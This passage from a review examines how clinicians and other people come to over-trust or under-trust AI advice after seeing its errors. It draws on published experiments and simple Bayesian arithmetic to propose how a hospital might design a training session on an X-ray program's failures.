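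According to the published counts, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the AI's first wrong recommendation, which came after four correct ones. They accepted the ten later wrong recommendations 51% of the time. Learning about the AI's mistakes evidently didn't make them better at catching later ones, unless the later cases were harder. They also kept using the AI. By the seventeenth case they had seen at least seven wrong recommendations, but 53 of the 68 (78%) still accepted the correct recommendation in that case, compared with an average of 84% for all correct recommendations.

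These comparisons are rough. Participants saw the cases in one of two fixed orders, so the effect of a case's content can't be separated from the effect of the cases before it. No group worked with an AI that was always right. The participants were mostly nurses, many of whom wouldn't make these diagnoses at work. The AI's accuracy also makes it hard to say how participants should have reacted, since someone who became much warier after several errors would have been right.

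Participants' trust ratings are even harder to interpret. People who had rated the previous recommendation one point higher on a seven-point scale rated the current one about 0.27 points higher. Choudhury and colleagues warn that this link doesn't establish a cause. It could arise because some people give higher ratings than others, rather than because trust or mistrust carries over from one case to the next. Their analysis related each rating to the previous rating, not to whether the previous recommendation was wrong, so it did not test how people react to an error. Trust declined over the session in one set of cases but not in the other.

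*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, incorrectly cites two studies as showing that clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even when the AI's performance stayed within expected limits.

One is the intensive-care simulation, in which physicians stopped more unsafe recommendations than safe ones. But the paper reports no measure of trust before and after an error, and a physician with well-judged trust should stop a dangerous dose anyway.

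In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues had 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers look for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands with an AI's help. Participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 5 before seeing any of its output and again at the end. The students' average fell from 4.1 to 3.4, and the qualified radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2.

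The drop of 0.7 points still left both averages above the middle of the scale, and it may not have been a reaction to errors. Nobody told the participants which answers were right. Each saw three examinations chosen at random from 21, of which the AI had judged 12 correctly, so about one participant in six will have seen no errors. Ten students and six radiographers gave no final rating, and if they were unusually trusting or distrustful, their absence would have changed the averages.

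Less trust was the right response in any case, because the AI got only 12 of 21 yes-or-no questions right, which is barely better than guessing. Rainey and colleagues chose it because it performed poorly on realistic images. Participants still made some use of it. After they saw its diagnosis, their accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points on the examinations it had judged correctly and fell by about 5 on the others. Trust ratings and behaviour may have moved in different directions, as they did for the spacecraft operators.

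In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees the records of four children and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, an AI highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. They found that the effect of a wrong suggestion depended on whether participants had completed their medical training, but this result isn't relevant to training people about AI.

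| | AI's suggestion right | AI's suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 decisions right | 0 of 4 decisions right |
| Medical training completed | 9 of 16 decisions right | 4 of 6 decisions right |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that trainees tend to accept the AI's suggestions uncritically and that experienced clinicians may be too sceptical of them. Both conclusions are plausible, and the first fits the mammography results. But the right-hand column contains only ten decisions, and the evidence that experienced clinicians were too sceptical is a difference of two decisions in 16. One of the two cases with a wrong suggestion also mistakenly included a sentence stating that the child had autism. Participants never learned whether the AI had been right, so the experiment can't show how either group would behave after discovering an error.

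Answering the planner's question would take a randomized trial of error-exposure training that counts both kinds of error. Strong and colleagues report that studies with targeted training on AI tools found better diagnosis and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices, but they did not formally assess those studies' reliability. Sánchez's selective review names one randomized trial that bears on whether training protects clinicians from wrong advice, the trial of physicians who had taken the 20-hour course. That trial randomized the errors in the advice rather than the training.

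## How to show failures without losing good advice

There is little evidence from clinicians, so a hospital planning a course on an AI's failures has to rely on experiments on other people, mostly volunteers recruited online. Those experiments show that a course that seems sensible can fail to help and may even do harm. They also suggest how to choose the cases and what to ask doctors to do with them.

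### Find out which way people err

A course on failures makes sense only if doctors accept too much wrong advice. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested such a course on people who instead rejected too much correct advice. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was right on eight reviews in ten. Everyone judged ten reviews, worked on eight more, then judged another ten. For 177 of them, the middle eight were a "debugging" exercise in which they looked for faults in the AI's answer and in the words it had highlighted as evidence, then learned whether the answer was right. The AI was wrong on four of the eight. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

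After the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they switched to it 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also got no better at resisting wrong advice. When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, compared with 64% before.

The exercise may not have caused the drop, since the changes did not differ significantly between people who did it and people who skipped it. Tiredness could explain some or all of the drop. But teaching participants to be suspicious of the AI was still a poor fit, because they already underestimated it and needed reasons to use it more. After the first ten reviews, they thought the AI had been right about 5.8 times, when it had been right eight times, and that they themselves had been right 6.6 times with its help.

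Groups differ in whether they trust AI advice too little or too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice, and wrong advice misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had first got right. Some strong teams rejected too much advice, while some weak teams accepted too much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people relied far too much on the AI for questions where it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When people rejected a wrong suggestion, they still got only 28.9% of the answers right, so noticing an error doesn't help much if people can't find the right answer themselves.

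Clinicians can trust a program too much or too little. The radiologists often followed wrong suggestions when reading mammograms, whereas the endoscopists rejected three correct answers for every mistake they caught. A hospital can't guess which group its doctors resemble, so it should measure how they do with and without the program before planning any training. If they already reject too much good advice, showing them the program's successes on films that doctors find hard would make more sense than showing them its failures. *AI, Take the Wheel* similarly recommends highlighting cases where the AI is confident and the user has struggled in the past.

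### Choose the mix of failures and successes

A set of teaching cases can cause overcorrection even in someone who reasons perfectly well from what they see. Suppose a doctor believes that the X-ray program is right 90% of the time, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had watched it read 20 films and get 18 right. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(18, 2). Each new film adds to the counts:

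estimated accuracy = (18 + successes seen) / (20 + films seen)

The doctor then goes to a session with ten hand-picked films, five of which the program got wrong. If the doctor treats them as a random sample of the program's work, the estimate of its accuracy falls to 23/30, or 77%. The doctor gets 80% right alone, so it now seems sensible to stop using the program, but doing so would mean ten fewer right answers in every 100 films. The doctor's mistake is treating hand-picked films as ordinary ones, and it involves no bias against algorithms or error in arithmetic.

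| Films in the session | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5 right, 5 wrong | 23/30 = 77% |
| 10 right, 5 wrong | 28/35 = 80% |
| 45 right, 5 wrong | 63/70 = 90% |

The program looks exactly as good as the doctor when people see the same five failures with ten successes. If they see those failures with 45 successes, which matches the program's real error rate, their estimate of its performance does not change.

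Experience also makes people less likely to be put off by failures. A doctor who had seen the program read 900 of 1,000 films correctly would still think it was 89.6% accurate after the session with five failures in ten. New users are the easiest to put off, along with long-standing users who seldom learn whether the program was right, because both groups have little evidence of its accuracy.

Showing failures at their real rate takes time, since doctors have to read 50 films to see five failures. A quicker alternative is to show ten films and explain that the instructor picked the failures on purpose and that the program is right on 90% of the hospital's films. A doctor who fully believed this would have no reason to lower their estimate of the program's accuracy.

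It is doubtful that people can discount vivid examples in this way. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites research in which a stated accuracy figure affected people's trust at first, but the effect faded quickly once they had watched the model at work. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time barely changed their scores (79.6%, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only its answers). Explaining how the instructor chose the cases might work better than giving a bare percentage, but that is a guess.

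People may reject good advice even when they estimate the AI's accuracy correctly. Those who did the debugging exercise rated its accuracy at about six in ten, almost the same before and after, but they followed less of its correct advice. Something other than a lower estimate must have made them more reluctant. The safest course is to show mostly ordinary cases, in realistic proportions, and to say which few are hand-picked. This recommendation rests mainly on arithmetic, because none of these experiments compared different mixes of cases among clinicians.

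### Pick failures that people can recognize

The most useful failures to show are those with a sign that doctors can spot in advance. Suppose ten of every 100 films come from patients with heart failure. The program gets five of those ten right, and 85 of the other 90. A doctor working alone gets 80% of each kind right. A doctor who has learned the pattern can rely on their own reading for the ten heart failure films and on the program for the rest, and will get 93 right (8 + 85) instead of the program's 90.

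If doctors see only a film that the program misread, they have to guess what went wrong. They might blame the patient's age, the quality of the film or the program as a whole. If the instructor also shows them a similar film that the program read correctly, they can compare the two to see the limits of the problem.

In 2021, Mozannar and colleagues tested this kind of teaching with 150 online workers, who could answer each question about a Wikipedia passage themselves or let an AI answer it. The researchers built the AI to be always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 first worked through nine teaching examples. For each, they answered the question, learned whether they and the AI were right, saw two examples that called for opposite decisions, and wrote the lesson in their own words.

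The teaching made no difference overall. On a scale from 0 to 100, the taught group scored 58.2 and an untaught group 57.6. But only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which put the taught group at a disadvantage. The taught group scored higher on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6, compared with 57.6), but not on the ones they handed over to the AI.

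Only 25 of the 50 had drawn the right lesson. They scored 62.8, and the other 25 scored 53.5. Part of that gap may be because people who can work out a pattern are also better at answering questions. In a third group, which saw highlighted words but no contrasting examples, only 14 of 50 drew the right lesson. This supports pairing examples with contrasting ones, although the two courses also used different examples and described them differently.

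An instructor should probably state the lesson if half of the class will miss it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) produced such lessons by using a computer method to find groups of similar cases where people ought to change how they treat the AI's advice. A language model then described each group in plain words. The researchers based the groups on how 25 people did on the task alone and with the AI, so the lessons dealt with mistakes that people really made.

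Participants judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. They all saw a card giving the average accuracy of the AI (78%) and of people (72%). The card also gave the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image, such as 90% on those with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. Some participants then took a series of lessons. In each, they tried an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and read a rule about when to use the AI on similar images. At the end, they repeated any lesson whose example they had got wrong.

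People who took the lessons got 82.6% of the test images right, compared with 77.2% for those who saw only the card. They also did a little better than the AI alone (79.0%) and people working alone (78.5%). They pressed the button to use the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of images compared with 16.5% without the lessons.

The same method had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, where people scored 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without. Even without lessons, people did far better with the AI than alone (52.8%) and slightly better than the AI by itself (72.9%), so they may have had fewer bad habits to correct. Showing the rules beside each question instead of giving lessons didn't help either. People scored 69.8% that way, though the drop could be due to chance.

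Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried a simpler approach. They recruited 225 online workers to detect fake reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some worked with an AI, and others worked with the AI and saw a warning whenever it was likely to do badly on a type of case, such as a note that it was only 20% accurate on that type.

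People with the AI and the warnings scored higher than people working alone on the review and bird tasks, but not on the satellite image task, where people were already about 90% accurate. This is weaker evidence for the warnings than the paper's summary suggests, because people who had the warnings did not score significantly higher overall than people who had the AI without them.

The results for particular groups of cases are more informative. The AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker. People who used it without warnings repeated those mistakes and did worse on woodpeckers than people with no AI. The warnings removed that harm. When the task was to spot fake reviews, a warning that the AI was poor at judging very short reviews didn't help people on those reviews, probably because they couldn't tell which were fake either. Their gain came from following the AI on the other reviews.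 Instead of overcorrecting, people who know where an AI is weak may become more comfortable relying on it elsewhere.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend short, memorable warnings that people can act on and that cover only common or serious failures. For a hospital, that probably means two or three warnings per course. The hospital should look for these failures in films that the manufacturer did not use to train the program, because the program will look too accurate on its training films. It should look again after every update, since an outdated warning could send doctors to check the wrong films.

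None of these tests involved clinicians. The closest evidence is a 2019 study, cited by Mozannar and colleagues, that asked 21 pathologists what they wanted to know about an AI before working with it. Their answers help in deciding what to include in an introduction, but they can't show whether that information improves diagnosis.

### Decide when the failures appear

Several experiments suggest that an early failure does more damage than a late one, at least among people who know the subject. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 40 pictures of insects and spiders to people who had studied entomology and people who had not. An AI had named 19 of the animals correctly and 21 wrongly. Half of each group saw all the correct names first, and the other half saw the wrong ones first.

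Participants who had studied entomology began with high trust if they saw correct names first, then lowered it as mistakes appeared. When the mistakes came first, trust started low and stayed low through the long run of correct names that followed. One person in this group noticed the improvement but found the earlier errors "too scandalous". Novices gave high ratings in either order, presumably because they couldn't recognize the mistakes.

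It was reasonable to have low trust in an AI that was wrong more than half the time. But it should worry a course planner that the knowledgeable group changed its mind so little when the evidence changed. Doctors resemble that group more than they resemble the novices. However, participants only rated their trust in the AI and never had to decide whether to use its answer.

*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) did measure how much people used an AI's advice. Its 208 participants assessed 14 legal cases before and after seeing the advice. They relied on it less for a while after an early error, but not after a late one. In the debugging exercise, too, the group that saw the AI's wrong answers first reduced its use of correct advice the most, from 43% to 29%, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

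Other results conflict with this. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, with no clear difference between the two. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched an AI classify 14 images with one false alarm or none. Trust was lowest when a serious false alarm came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a minor one came last. The drop was clear only for people playing military operators, not for those playing social media moderators.

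The participants gave those ratings right after the last image, so if the AI got that image wrong, they saw no later correct answers that could restore their trust. Similarly, doctors whose training session ended on its most shocking case would go back to work with that case fresh in their minds.

Together, the experiments suggest putting hand-picked failures in the middle, with ordinary cases before and after. The opening cases should include an ordinary mistake or two, because a perfect start would lead doctors to expect perfection. But early failures aren't always harmful. In the spacecraft experiment, the aid failed on the operators' first fault and they kept using it, though they had gauges to check it against.

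### Give feedback on both records

Doctors need to see both their own accuracy and the program's, over enough films for the difference to show. If the program gets nine films out of ten right, a doctor who is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of matching or beating it. If the program gets 45 out of 50 right, that chance drops to about 5%.

Any comparison of the doctor's score with the program's should leave out the films picked to show the program's failures. If ten films include five of those failures, the program scores five, while a doctor who found the films no harder than usual would expect to score eight. Announcing these totals would give the doctor misleading evidence that the program is the worse reader.

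*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that feedback generally raised trust and accuracy over a series of predictions. But when people had trusted the AI and it had done worse than they would have done alone, they trusted it less on the next case, and that loss of trust was associated with larger errors. This analysis was exploratory, but if it is right, a session should continue for some time after each failure so that doctors don't leave while still reacting to it.

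Feedback may also not be enough if people aren't told the rules. In the traffic-light experiment, another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method, without being told the rules. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the 77.2% scored by people who had no lessons, or clearly worse than the 82.6% scored by people who learned the rules.

In a study using fictional cases, nurses and physicians learned after each case whether the AI had been right, but they kept accepting about half of its wrong recommendations. They learned from the feedback that the AI made mistakes, but not how to recognize the next one.

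### Teach a check, not general suspicion

People can follow an AI even when they have good reason to doubt it. The participants in *Misplaced Trust* (2020) could usually do the task correctly by themselves, and they had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, as well as the expertise to understand it. They still followed its incorrect recommendations. Confidence figures can also mislead. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, the AI's confidence was too high on four of its eight mistakes, and people who saw the confidence were more likely to follow the AI on those four than people who saw only its answer.

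Another option is to teach people how AI works in general. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022) studied such lessons with members of the public. These lessons alone are unlikely to be enough for clinicians, since wrong suggestions still misled the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

A check specifies what doctors should look at and what they should do about it. For the X-ray program, the instruction might be: "When the report lists pneumonia, check whether the patient has swollen legs and no fever. If so, read the film again as if there were no report. Otherwise, accept the report unless you can name a specific finding against it." The last sentence protects good advice by ruling out vague doubt as a reason to overrule the program.

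The sign has to be fairly specific. In the earlier example, ten of the 100 films came from patients with heart failure. Suppose the doctor recognizes eight of those ten patients and wrongly suspects heart failure in five of the other 90. The doctor will get about 92 films right, compared with the program's 90. If the doctor wrongly suspects heart failure in 20 of the 90, the total falls to just under 90, and the check no longer helps. An instructor should therefore have doctors practise on patients who lack the sign as well as those who have it.

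The best evidence for teaching people to check a program's output comes from the operators, who could resolve any doubt by taking a few readings. The intensive-care physicians seem to have caught unsafe doses without looking at the chart again, so a check that sounds sensible may not match how clinicians catch mistakes. Before building a course around a check, a hospital should try it on a few dozen past cases to see whether doctors who use it can tell the program's correct reports from its wrong ones.

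### A sample session

The plan below is for doctors who have been accepting too many mistakes from the program that is right on 90% of films. It takes about 90 minutes if each film takes a minute. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Stage | Films | Program wrong on | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | None | | The instructor gives the program's accuracy and the doctors' own average on recent local films, and explains which films in the session are hand-picked. |
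| Ordinary films | 20 | 2 | Doctors read each film, see the report, decide, and learn the right answer. |
| Warning signs | 8 | 4 | The instructor teaches two signs. For each, doctors see two failures, both paired with a similar film that the program read correctly. They write down the rule, and the instructor corrects it. |
| Practice | 30 | 3 | Doctors use the check on ordinary films, with the right answer after each one. They then repeat any warning sign they misunderstood. |
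| Review | None | | Doctors compare their own unaided first readings with the program's reports over the 50 ordinary films. |

The proportions also allow for doctors who ignore the explanation and treat every film as typical. If they start with the Beta(18, 2) belief, their estimate of the program's accuracy falls to 83% after the warning signs (40/48) and recovers to 86% by the end (67/78), so it stays above their own 80% throughout. A hospital with a different program would need to redo this calculation, because a set of films that keeps the estimate above 80% could still put off doctors who are right 88% of the time.

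The instructor can check during the session whether doctors are becoming too suspicious of the program. The quickest way is to read the rules they have written. A doctor who writes "be careful with this program" has learned to distrust it, while "reread the film if the legs are swollen and there is no fever" is a rule a colleague could follow. The instructor can also ask doctors how many of the next 100 ordinary films they expect the program to get right. An answer of 70 suggests that the hand-picked failures have led the doctor to underestimate the program, and that the doctor needs to see more ordinary films before leaving.

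The choices that doctors make in the practice stage matter more than either answer. If they overrule more reports on films with a warning sign and about as many as before on the others, they have learned when to doubt the program. If they overrule more of both, they have become generally wary. Suppose 20 doctors take the session and together read 540 practice films on which the program is right. If they used to reject 16 correct reports in that many films and now reject 32, the share of correct reports they reject has risen by about three percentage points. To make up for that, the share of the program's errors they catch would need to rise by 27 points.

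A group of doctors can also remain too trusting, doing the check as a formality and then accepting the report anyway. More lectures about the dangers of AI are unlikely to help them. The instructor should ask them to say what they found before they decide. If they found the sign but still accepted a wrong report, the instructor should ask what would have changed their mind.
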